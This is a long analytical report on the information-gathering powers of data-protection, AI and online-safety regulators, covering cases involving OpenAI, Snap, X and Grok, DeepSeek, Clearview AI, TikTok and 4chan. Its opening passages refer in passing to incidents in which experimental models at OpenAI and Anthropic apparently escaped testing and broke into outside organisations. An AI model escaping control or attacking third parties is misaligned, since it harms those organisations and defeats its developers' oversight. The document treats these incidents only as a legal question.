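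One argument for a wider reading is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Before the incidents, Bizzaro and Napolitano argued in a 2025 journal article that a system loses the research privilege once someone uses it in a real environment with real data. Uuk told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. This is hard to dispute as policy but less certain as law, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. Nobody intended these models to attack other organisations, so a court might well find that no such trial took place.

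The Commission has suggested another route, telling MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would judge each incident separately. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers in-house use. He was writing for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The Act applies to AI *systems* that a company puts into service, which includes supplying them for its own use in the EU. For general-purpose *models*, however, it mentions only placing them on the market, and use by an American lab's own staff does not obviously count as placing a model on the EU market.

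Pistillo still concludes that the Act probably applies to in-house use, unless a company develops and uses the AI solely for scientific research. But he would leave research and testing *before* in-house use outside the Act. On his reading, the Commission would need to show that the escaped models were already in use inside the companies, not just being tested. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, gives the Commission some support. It exempts providers from the duties on models they use for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Breaking into an outside organisation could affect those rights.

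A better argument for the Commission is that a company breaks the law by failing to foresee that its agent could get out, whether or not the escape itself falls under the Act. The break-in would be evidence of that failure. The risks that providers must assess and reduce under Article 55 expressly include those that may stem from "the development" of a model. The Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, spells this out by requiring signatories to assess risks throughout the model's life, including before release, and to continue developing it only if they find the risks acceptable. Bloomberg's sources described much the same theory, a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would also explain why the AI Office asked the companies how they had changed their risk assessment.

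This argument depends on what happened to the models afterwards. Pistillo separates in-house use from the duties that providers have before releasing models that the Act covers. If OpenAI or Anthropic later released an escaped model in the EU, it is fairly natural to apply the duty to the period when they were building it. If a company abandoned the model or kept it in-house permanently, it may never have been a provider with duties for that model, and the Commission would again have to argue about internal use. The companies could also reply that the Code is voluntary, so its detailed promises can help to interpret Article 55 but cannot widen the Act.

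The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported Virkkunen's view, on 9 October, that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging incidents one by one does not give companies legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. In his view, the risk begins when the technology exists, not when a company puts it on sale.

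Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. This is too strong, because Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider withdraw a model. But the penalty for refusing is also a fine, so he is largely right about the sanctions.

The Commission has been able to collect answers without settling how far the exemption goes, but it would have to settle that before fining anyone. It would need to identify the duty that OpenAI or Anthropic broke, and a company that disagreed could take the question to the Court of Justice.

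## What can data-protection authorities demand, and what have they obtained from AI companies?

Data-protection authorities can order a company to hand over any information they need for their work, and can enter its premises. In the EU these powers come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, so the authorities were questioning chatbot companies before the AI Office existed. Companies that wanted to stay on the European market have given the authorities risk assessments and descriptions of training data, and changed their products. Some companies with no office in Europe have answered only in part or replied that European law does not apply to them.

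The GDPR applies when a company processes personal data, which includes collecting, storing or using information about an identifiable person. Training an unreleased model on web pages about real people counts, so the dispute over whether the AI Act covers a model still under test matters much less for data-protection authorities. Geography limits them more. If a company has no establishment in the EU, the GDPR covers it only when it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour.

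### What an authority can ask for

Article 58(1) of the GDPR lets an authority order a company to provide "any information it requires for the performance of its tasks". The authority can also carry out audits, obtain access to personal data, and enter premises and examine equipment, though national law may require a warrant. The AI Office's powers over models do not let it enter a developer's offices. A data-protection authority can also ask for training data if it includes personal data.

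Under Article 31 of the GDPR, a company must cooperate with the authority when asked. Failing to do so is a breach in its own right, with a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for refusing access or disobeying an order.

The GDPR also requires companies to keep documents that an authority can ask for by name, as with the AI Act's technical file. Article 30 requires a record of why a company uses personal data, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data, any transfers abroad and, where possible, when the company will delete the data. Small firms have some exemptions. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before a company starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the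 risks and what the company will do about them. Its date is evidence of whether the company completed it before processing began. Under Article 5(2), the company must also be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's principles.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses formal notices under the Data Protection Act 2018. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also replaces the ICO with a new Information Commission, extended them:

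| Notice | Who receives it | What the regulator can demand | What the 2025 Act added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | A company that handles personal data, or anyone else with information about a suspected breach | Answers to written questions | Specified documents as well as information |
| Assessment notice | A company that handles personal data | Entry to premises, a look at documents and equipment, and interviews with staff who are willing | A report by an approved expert, at the company's expense |
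| Interview notice | Current and former managers and staff, when the regulator suspects a breach | Attendance at an interview and answers to questions | The whole notice |

The interview notice lets the ICO question people who could previously decline to talk to it, such as an engineer who had argued against a launch and then left the company. The expert report may prove just as useful for AI, since few regulators have staff who can examine a model themselves. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover for ignoring a notice, and knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer to an information notice is a crime. The ICO cannot use the notices to obtain confidential legal advice on data protection, and people have some protection against incriminating themselves.

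### Italy and OpenAI

The most complete public record of an authority questioning an AI developer comes from Italy. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, learnt of it from the press. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. Five days later the Garante sent OpenAI a request for information. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the case, lists the topics: how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13, and what had happened on 20 March.

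On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the halt if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data in training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT, and give people a way to object and to have errors corrected or deleted. It could no longer justify training on users' chats as part of its contract with them, and had to rely on their consent or on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that allows processing without consent if the company's interests outweigh the effect on people. It had to ask users their age and plan a proper age check. It also had to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed with the Garante in advance. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the seven most urgent conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy.

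The halt produced changes faster than the requests for information produced answers. OpenAI made most of the changes within a month, but took 45 days to answer the Garante's request of 4 April, replying on 19 May. The Garante found the answers incomplete and sent a second request in October, which OpenAI answered in November, again after 45 days.

OpenAI gave the Garante only a general account of its training data. It said it had trained its model on text from the public internet, licensed data, and material from users and hired trainers. In its second reply it added that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It argued that it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needed it to learn how language works. When the Garante asked whether OpenAI used particular techniques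 to pick out names, places and dates in the training text, OpenAI referred it to its answer to another question. OpenAI attached six documents to the second reply. Five concerned age checks or the privacy policy, and none was a sample of the data.

The sixth document, an undated assessment of OpenAI's legitimate interests, was more damaging. It was meant to justify training on personal data. After a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it had finished the first draft on 24 February 2023, nearly three months after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had already handed over its impact assessment, whose first draft dated from the same day in February.

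The Garante found a breach because OpenAI could not show that it had chosen legitimate interests as its legal basis before it began processing personal data. OpenAI objected that the GDPR had not applied to it before ChatGPT's launch, and that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview without expecting such success. The Garante answered that a company offers a service when it puts the service online, whether or not it expects people to use it. The timing was enough to establish a breach, so the Garante did not have to decide whether legitimate interests were a sufficient basis, and the larger question of whether the training itself was lawful remained open.

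In its decision, published in December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, none of it for withholding information. Of this, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, the poor explanations to the public and the lack of age checks. Another €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for disobeying the order on the information campaign, because OpenAI had placed an interview and advertisements in newspapers without agreeing them with the Garante first. The remaining €320,000 was for failing to report the March bug to the Garante. OpenAI had reported it to the Irish authority within the 72-hour deadline, expecting the Irish to pass it on, but it had no Irish company yet and 440 of the affected users were in Italy.

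### The Rome judgment

OpenAI appealed to Rome's ordinary court, which in March 2025 suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision because the Garante was no longer the right authority to decide, and it did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main establishment in one EU country deals with that country's authority as the lead, even if its users are all over Europe. A company with no establishment in the EU can face every national authority separately. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish company on 15 February 2024. The Garante had notified OpenAI of the suspected breaches 20 days earlier, and it issued its decision almost nine months after the recognition. It had tried to divide the case by sending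 Ireland the breaches it considered to be continuing, such as inaccurate statements about people, and keeping those it considered finished before that February.

The court rejected the division. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body on which the national authorities sit. Under that opinion, jurisdiction is not fixed until the final decision, so if a company sets up in the EU before then, the pending case moves to the new lead authority. The court added that the Garante's approach would make its jurisdiction depend on what kind of breach it eventually found, so a judge would have to examine the merits to decide who had jurisdiction. Other authorities that had started their own cases against OpenAI had handed their files to Ireland.

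*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, finds this unpersuasive. OpenAI's conduct at the launch was over before it had an Irish establishment, and the ruling's critics doubt that Ireland can punish conduct with which it had no connection at the time. If they are right, a company can launch across Europe from abroad, open an office once investigations begin, and leave no authority able to fine it for the launch. The court would answer that the Board's opinion provides for a transfer, so the case continues in Dublin. But the opinion is guidance, and the EU's Court of Justice has not settled whether the opinion can give Ireland power over conduct that had already ended. The ruling's reasoning works well for keeping one authority in charge of a continuing problem, but less well for a breach that consists of something missing on the first day.

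The judgment seems to have affected the fine more than the information the Garante gathered. In the Board's view, information an authority gathers while it is competent remains valid, and its successor can use it. The Rome court also accepted that the Garante had been entitled to open the case. So nothing in the judgment would stop the Irish authority from using the undated assessment or the two sets of replies.

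Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported that the Garante had removed the decision from its website after the suspension. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment and lists no appeal by the Garante, which is weak evidence that it did not appeal. The Garante has continued to act against American chatbot companies since the ruling. In July 2026 it fined the maker of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, €158,000 over its handling of data, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

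### Snap's risk assessment

In early 2023 Snap, the American company behind Snapchat, added My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, to the app, which had millions of British teenage users. The ICO opened an investigation that June, beginning with the impact assessment Snap had already written. In October it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which gave Snap a chance to reply to the ICO's provisional view that the company had not adequately assessed the risks of generative AI, particularly to children between 13 and 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop processing British users' data for My AI.

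Snap replied with a fuller assessment in November 2023. In May 2024 the ICO concluded that the new version met the requirements of Article 35 and closed the case without an enforcement notice or a fine. It said Snap had shown that it had appropriate safeguards in place, and warned other companies to assess the risks of generative AI before they release a product.

The ICO got what it asked for within a few months without having to win a court case, and it probably made Snap think harder about teenagers. But the law requires the assessment before the processing begins, and millions of people had been using My AI for months by the time Snap produced one that satisfied the ICO. The Garante treated a late document as a breach that warranted a fine of millions of euros, while the ICO let Snap correct the problem. Companies that expect the British response have less reason to write a thorough assessment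 before launch, since they can improve it if the regulator asks.

The published outcome of the Snap case depended on whether the company's impact assessment was good enough, although the ICO also had the power to inspect Snap's systems and interview willing staff. An impact assessment is the company's own account of its risks, and a better-written one does not by itself make a chatbot safer.

### Ireland, X and Grok

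Many large American technology companies, including Elon Musk's social network X, have their main EU establishment in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) the lead authority for much of the industry. In July 2024 users noticed that X had a setting, switched on by default, that let it use their public posts to train Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. The DPC told reporters that it was surprised, as it had been talking to X about the matter for months. It had evidently not learned from those talks when the training on users' posts would start.

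In August the DPC applied to Ireland's High Court for an urgent order to suspend or restrict the processing. It was the first time the DPC had used this power, which allows it to stop processing but not to obtain information. Within days X agreed not to use the posts it had collected from people in the EU and the wider European Economic Area between 7 May and 1 August 2024. X made the commitment permanent in September, and the DPC dropped the case. The DPC got this result quickly in large part because it could take an Irish company to an Irish court.

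Because X settled, no judge ruled on whether training on the posts was lawful. The DPC put the general question to the European Data Protection Board instead. In December 2024 the Board replied that legitimate interests can justify training an AI model on personal data if the company passes a test of necessity and balance, and that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model from which someone could extract personal data remains subject to the GDPR, which gives authorities an argument for demanding information about the finished model as well as its training data.

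The DPC opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into whether X had lawfully used European users' public posts to train Grok. In February 2026 it opened a second, into Grok's creation of sexualised images of real people, including children. The second inquiry also involved the regulators of online platforms. The 2024 promise covered one batch of posts from a period of about three months and did not require X to explain how it had trained Grok before or since. An inquiry with compulsory questions can establish that.

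### DeepSeek's reply

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot worldwide in January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind it which personal data they collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, whether they stored the data in China, and what they used to train the system. It gave them 20 days to answer, according to its press release, Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025).

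The companies behind DeepSeek answered the next day. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante checked and found that the app had gone from the stores, but the website still worked in Italy and people with accounts could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was offering a service to people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR.

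On 30 January the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation. It called DeepSeek's reply wholly insufficient (Garante Privacy, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The first breach it listed was of the duty to cooperate under Article 31, because DeepSeek had failed to clarify the main facts about its processing. The Garante held that DeepSeek's belief that the law did not apply was no defence. It also listed as breaches a privacy policy only in English, the storage of data in China and the lack of a representative in the EU.

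The Garante imposed a ban but did not get the information it had asked for. It knew that the data went to China from DeepSeek's published privacy policy, and the company's reply did not answer the question about training. The ban was also only partly effective. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who already had the app could still use it and that the website remained open. A year later the order was still in force, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of how regulators around the world dealt with the company.

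That study is less critical of DeepSeek than this episode might suggest. It finds that the company eventually made meaningful corrections, though more reluctantly in Europe than elsewhere, and suggests that a small company facing many regulators at once may have dealt first with those that mattered most to it. DeepSeek's response to another Italian authority fits this explanation. In June 2025 the country's competition regulator, which also protects consumers, began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its answers could be false. It closed the case in exchange for binding commitments from the same two companies that had told the Garante they were not in the Italian market, as Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported. DeepSeek may also have cooperated because promising clearer warnings is much easier than explaining where its training data came from.

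*DeepSeek One Year Later* identifies Article 27 of the GDPR as a useful way to reach foreign companies, because it obliges most of those subject to the regulation to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative must keep a copy of the company's Article 30 records of data processing and cooperate with authorities, and Article 58(1) allows an authority to order the representative itself to provide information. But the duty is least effective against the companies for which it matters most, because those that deny being subject to the GDPR will not appoint a representative.

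An authority's physical powers are also of little use against a company with no local office. The Garante carried out 130 inspections in 2025, took 506 corrective or punitive decisions and collected more than €37 million in fines, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). The inspections it describes covered subjects such as digital identity, school registers, cameras and the monitoring of workers in Italy. For AI services abroad, the Garante relied on orders, including a provisional ban on Clothoff, an app from a company in the British Virgin Islands that produces fake nude images. It does have jurisdiction over users in Italy, and it also warned users of services such as Clothoff, Grok and ChatGPT that sharing deepfakes of people without their consent could break the law.

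### Clearview AI and the limits of a fine

Clearview AI has tested these limits longer than any other company. The American firm collected billions of photographs of faces from the public internet and built a search engine that lets police identify a person from a picture. It has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there.

France's authority, the CNIL, sent Clearview a questionnaire after receiving complaints, and Clearview answered only part of it. In November 2021 the CNIL ordered it to stop collecting the data of people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it held. Clearview did not reply. In October 2022 the CNIL fined it €20 million, the maximum, and its findings included a breach of the duty to cooperate under Article 31. It also ordered Clearview to comply within two months or pay €100,000 for each day of delay. In 2023 it added €5.2 million because Clearview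 had sent no proof of compliance.

Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch authority said the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct, and it began looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. Clearview's lawyer called the Dutch decision unenforceable. He may have been right, because collecting a European fine from a company with no European assets would require help from American courts. The French authority, the CNIL, also found that Clearview had failed to cooperate, which made its decision more complete but got it no more answers.

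OpenAI had a reason to cooperate that Clearview lacked. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly active users in Italy when the Garante halted it, and OpenAI wanted them back. Clearview did not sell in Europe, so European authorities had no sales to interrupt. DeepSeek was in between, because it had users in Italy but could remove its app from the Italian stores itself and leave its website running.

The ICO fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. Clearview appealed on jurisdiction and initially won in October 2023. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's service was connected with monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, which would normally bring a foreign company under British law. But it found that its customers were foreign police and security agencies and their contractors, and concluded that the law did not cover processing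 on behalf of foreign states.

The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that a private company does not share a foreign government's exemption merely because it sells to that government, and that Clearview was itself monitoring behaviour by collecting and indexing the photographs, even if no employee was watching a particular person. The second point matters beyond facial recognition because AI developers also scrape personal data from the web in bulk, although it is much less clear whether scraping text to train a chatbot counts as monitoring behaviour. The Upper Tribunal sent the rest of the appeal back to the First-tier Tribunal. If the ICO wins there too, it will still have to collect the fine from a company with no office in Britain.

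## What can online-safety regulators demand about AI?

Online-safety regulators can make a social network or search engine hand over internal documents about its AI and explain how its algorithms work. In the EU and the UK they can also inspect its offices. They have used these powers to ask about AI search, recommendation algorithms and, most of all, Grok, which X built into its social network. Legislators designed the powers for services where people share or find content, so they do not always cover standalone chatbots. As of early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had decided whether X broke the law over Grok.

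### The Commission's powers over very large platforms

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission enforces these rules itself. Under Articles 34 and 35, each company must assess every year the large-scale risks that its service creates, including risks from its algorithms, and reduce them. It must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks before launch, and keep the documents supporting its assessments for at least three years.

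Article 67 lets the Commission ask for more information by simple request, which a company can decline, or by formal decision, which it must answer. The AI Office has similar powers over AI products. The Commission can also question the platform's auditors and any business likely to know about a suspected breach, which could include an AI developer whose model the platform uses.

Article 68 allows the Commission to interview anyone who consents. Under Article 69, its inspectors can enter offices, copy records, seal rooms, question staff, and make the company explain its IT systems, algorithms and handling of data. Article 72, on monitoring, allows the Commission to order the company to give access to its databases and algorithms, explain them, and keep documents. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help. It can use most of these powers before it opens formal proceedings.

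| | DSA: a very large platform | AI Act: a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The platform, its auditors and other businesses likely to know about a suspected breach | The provider |
| Ignoring a first written request | No fine if it was a simple request | Fine |
| Highest fine for a false answer | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Highest fine for breaking the main duties | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
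| Offices and staff | Entry to offices, questions to staff during an inspection, voluntary interviews | No right to enter or to question staff |
| Technical access | Databases and algorithms, with explanations | The model itself, including source code and weights |
| Order to keep documents | Yes | No |
| Daily charge | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Mentioned, with no rules |

The AI Act is stricter about written requests and gives officials more to test, but the DSA gives them better ways to find out why a company made a decision, such as launching a feature after staff had raised concerns. A DSA request can also cover images that people made with another company's AI, because the platform's duties apply to whatever spreads on it. Since July 2026, the Omnibus has narrowed the gap between the two laws by giving the AI Office its own inspection powers over AI inside these platforms.

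### The 2024 requests about generative AI

On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent requests for information about generative AI to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. It asked how they were reducing the risks of chatbots stating falsehoods, deepfakes spreading widely, and automated manipulation misleading voters. It also asked for their internal risk assessments on subjects from elections to the protection of children. Because the European elections were three months away, the answers about voting were due on 5 April, before the rest.

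Microsoft did not supply some of the internal documents and data that the Commission had requested about Bing. On 17 May the Commission sent a binding request, giving the company until 27 May to answer or risk fines and daily charges. It was particularly interested in two features, Copilot in Bing and Image Creator, and said it suspected that Bing might have breached the DSA. The Commission moved from a voluntary request to a compulsory one in about two months, and Microsoft had most of that time to answer the original questions.

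The public learnt about these requests from press releases, which did not include the full questions or the companies' answers. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a study of the Commission's requests to X, calls enforcement of the DSA substantially opaque because the Commission publishes so few legal documents about its methods, sources and results. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some answers confidential, but without the full questions, outsiders cannot tell whether they were good and other regulators cannot learn from them.

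### X and Grok in the EU

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 over issues including illegal content and disinformation. In May 2024 it made a binding request for information about X's content moderation team, which X had cut by almost 20%, and its assessments of the risks from generative AI.

On 17 January 2025 the Commission also required X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system, the algorithm that chooses which posts people see, and about recent changes to it. It ordered X to keep documents about any changes it made to the system during the rest of 2025. It also required access to some of X's commercial APIs, so that officials could study how posts spread and how X moderated them. With this data they could check X's documents against what happened on the platform.

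A year later the Commission extended this case to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. If X planned the switch during 2025, the retention order should have preserved the documents about it, even if the Commission did not know of the plan when it sent the order.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could give Grok a photograph of a real person and have it produce a sexualised version. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 such images of children. On 8 January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings to find out whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU (European Commission,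 *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* reported that the Commission is examining, among other things, whether X carried out a targeted risk assessment and submitted it before launching Grok's features. As in Italy's case against OpenAI, a missing or late assessment would be easier to prove than a poor one, because the Commission would not need to judge how well X understood the risk.

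X's published reports suggest that the Commission may have found little. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because each of its three variants is either part of X or a system related to it.

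X might reply that xAI's chatbot is a separate service available on the platform. That argument seems weak for the Grok account that answered users' posts in public, and stronger for the standalone Grok app. The Commission's eventual decision should settle how far a platform can leave its own AI out of its risk assessments. If platforms can do this, the Commission will learn least from the assessments about the newest features.

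Vergnolle also cites journalists who reported, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Commission could have asked X for that number under Article 67, and may have done so, but the public learnt it from the press.

The Commission had not decided the Grok case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. One part of the older case took two years and ended in December 2025 with the first fine under the DSA. The Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue check marks, its archive of advertisements and its limits on researchers' access to public data. Officials could observe much of this conduct from outside the company. They had not yet finished the parts on illegal content, for which internal evidence matters more.

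X has since changed its practices, and in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed measures (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). A decision against Grok would probably meet the same opposition from Washington, so the Commission has reason to gather more evidence than it would otherwise need.

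### Ofcom's information notices

Under section 100 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can demand "any information that they require" to carry out its online-safety work or to decide whether to act. Ofcom can make a company generate information that the company does not yet hold. It can also watch remotely as the company runs or tests its algorithms. Other sections allow it to commission an expert report on a company, interview staff and enter premises.

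The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. An information notice can require a company to name a senior manager as responsible for the answer. If the company then commits an offence, for example by giving information it knows to be false, prosecutors can charge the manager with failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The EU's AI Act and DSA do not make managers personally liable in this way.

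In February 2026 Ofcom sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X asking for figures such as how many posts they had removed and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the notices in the High Court, where X called its notice the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and said that answering would cost millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

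The companies also argued that Ofcom was using section 100 to get around the limits of the Act's separate system of transparency reports, which requires less information and could not begin until June 2026. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the court rejected this argument on 30 October because transparency reports exist to publish information, whereas Ofcom wanted the figures for its own work and might not be legally able to publish them.

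TikTok also argued that Ofcom had wanted such a database since late 2024 and had looked for a legal justification afterwards. The judges accepted that Ofcom might have wanted the information early, but found that it had consulted the companies and kept an open mind. The ruling leaves Ofcom free to collect information before it suspects anyone of wrongdoing, which is especially useful to a regulator that is still learning how platforms use AI.

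### TikTok's wrong figures and 4chan's silence

Ofcom's largest fine so far over an information request was for an inaccurate answer. In 2023 it asked TikTok how many people used Family Pairing, a feature that lets parents control a teenager's account. The regulator wanted the figures for a public report on how video platforms protect children. TikTok answered in September, then told Ofcom in December that the data was wrong and blamed a technical problem.

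Ofcom found that TikTok had failed to check its data properly and had been slow to report the error. Ofcom received accurate but incomplete data in March 2024, more than seven months after the original deadline, and had to leave details about the feature out of its report. In July 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million under an older law on video platforms, after a 25% discount because TikTok accepted the findings. Ofcom did not have to prove that TikTok had meant to mislead it, but it learnt of the error only because TikTok reported it.

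In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan, an American message board with anonymous users, for its assessment of the risks from illegal content, which the Act requires, and then for its worldwide revenue, which Ofcom needs to calculate the maximum fine. 4chan answered neither request. Ofcom sent the revenue notice by email, with copies to 4chan's addresses for advertising and the press. If 4chan did not have the information, it had to explain why, according to Ofcom's *4chan Provisional Decision Letter 1* (2025).

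In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan still did not comply, and the daily charge reached its maximum of £6,000, according to Ofcom's *Resources and costs enforcement action against 4chan*. A charge of £100 a day was unlikely to persuade a company that rejected Ofcom's authority. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000 for breaching other duties. This included £50,000 for failing in its risk-assessment duty, so 4chan did not avoid that penalty by refusing to send Ofcom the assessment.

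4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that its demands violated their right to free speech. Curcio (2026) reported in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that the judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign government bodies from lawsuits. The judge did not decide whether the demands violated free speech or whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States.

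The result looks like a victory for Ofcom but helps it little in practice. 4chan has no premises in Britain, so Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce the fines, and 4chan could then raise its free-speech arguments. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026), who represents 4chan, interprets the judge's remarks as a warning that Ofcom would lose. On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts obstruct Ofcom, it may at some point have to accept that it cannot recover the money.

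Because 4chan has users in Britain, Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block the site, or to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from it. The authorities pursuing Clearview lacked this option. The legal threshold for such orders is high, and Ofcom says it is unlikely to seek blocks routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and the provider introduced the checks (Ofcom, 2026).

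### Ofcom and Grok

Ofcom contacted X about Grok's sexualised images on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that Grok's account could no longer create intimate images of people. Ofcom sent its first binding requests the following week, after X had announced the change. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

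The investigation covers X but not xAI's standalone Grok service. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if it talks only to one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not regulate the illegal images the chatbot creates unless users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom was still questioning xAI about its age checks for pornography, but it could not investigate how the standalone Grok created illegal images.

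Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has partly filled this gap. On the same day, it opened an investigation into X and xAI, covering the development and use of Grok. Making a sexualised image from a real person's photograph involves personal data whether or not anyone shares the result, so the ICO can ask about such images even when Ofcom cannot.

Ofcom's formal powers did lead to at least one discovery. While analysing the evidence, it found that some users who had not proved their age could still see pornography on X in particular circumstances. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that this was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it. In October Ofcom set aside its questions about child safety, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. After nine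 months it had not issued a provisional decision, but it promised another update before the end of the year.

### Australia's transparency notices

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can send a company a notice requiring it to report on what it does to meet the "basic online safety expectations" for internet services. The government sets these expectations under the Online Safety Act 2021, and since 2024 they have included expectations about generative AI. Companies do not break the law by falling short of an expectation, but a court can fine a company that does not report fully.

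In February 2023 the Commissioner sent notices to Twitter, Google, TikTok, Twitch and Discord about child sexual abuse material. Twitter became part of X Corp three weeks later. X left some questions unanswered, including how quickly it responded to reports of such material and how it detected the material in live streams. The Commissioner found other answers incomplete or inaccurate, and in October 2023 issued X a penalty of A$610,500. Google received only a formal warning, for answering specific questions with general or combined figures.

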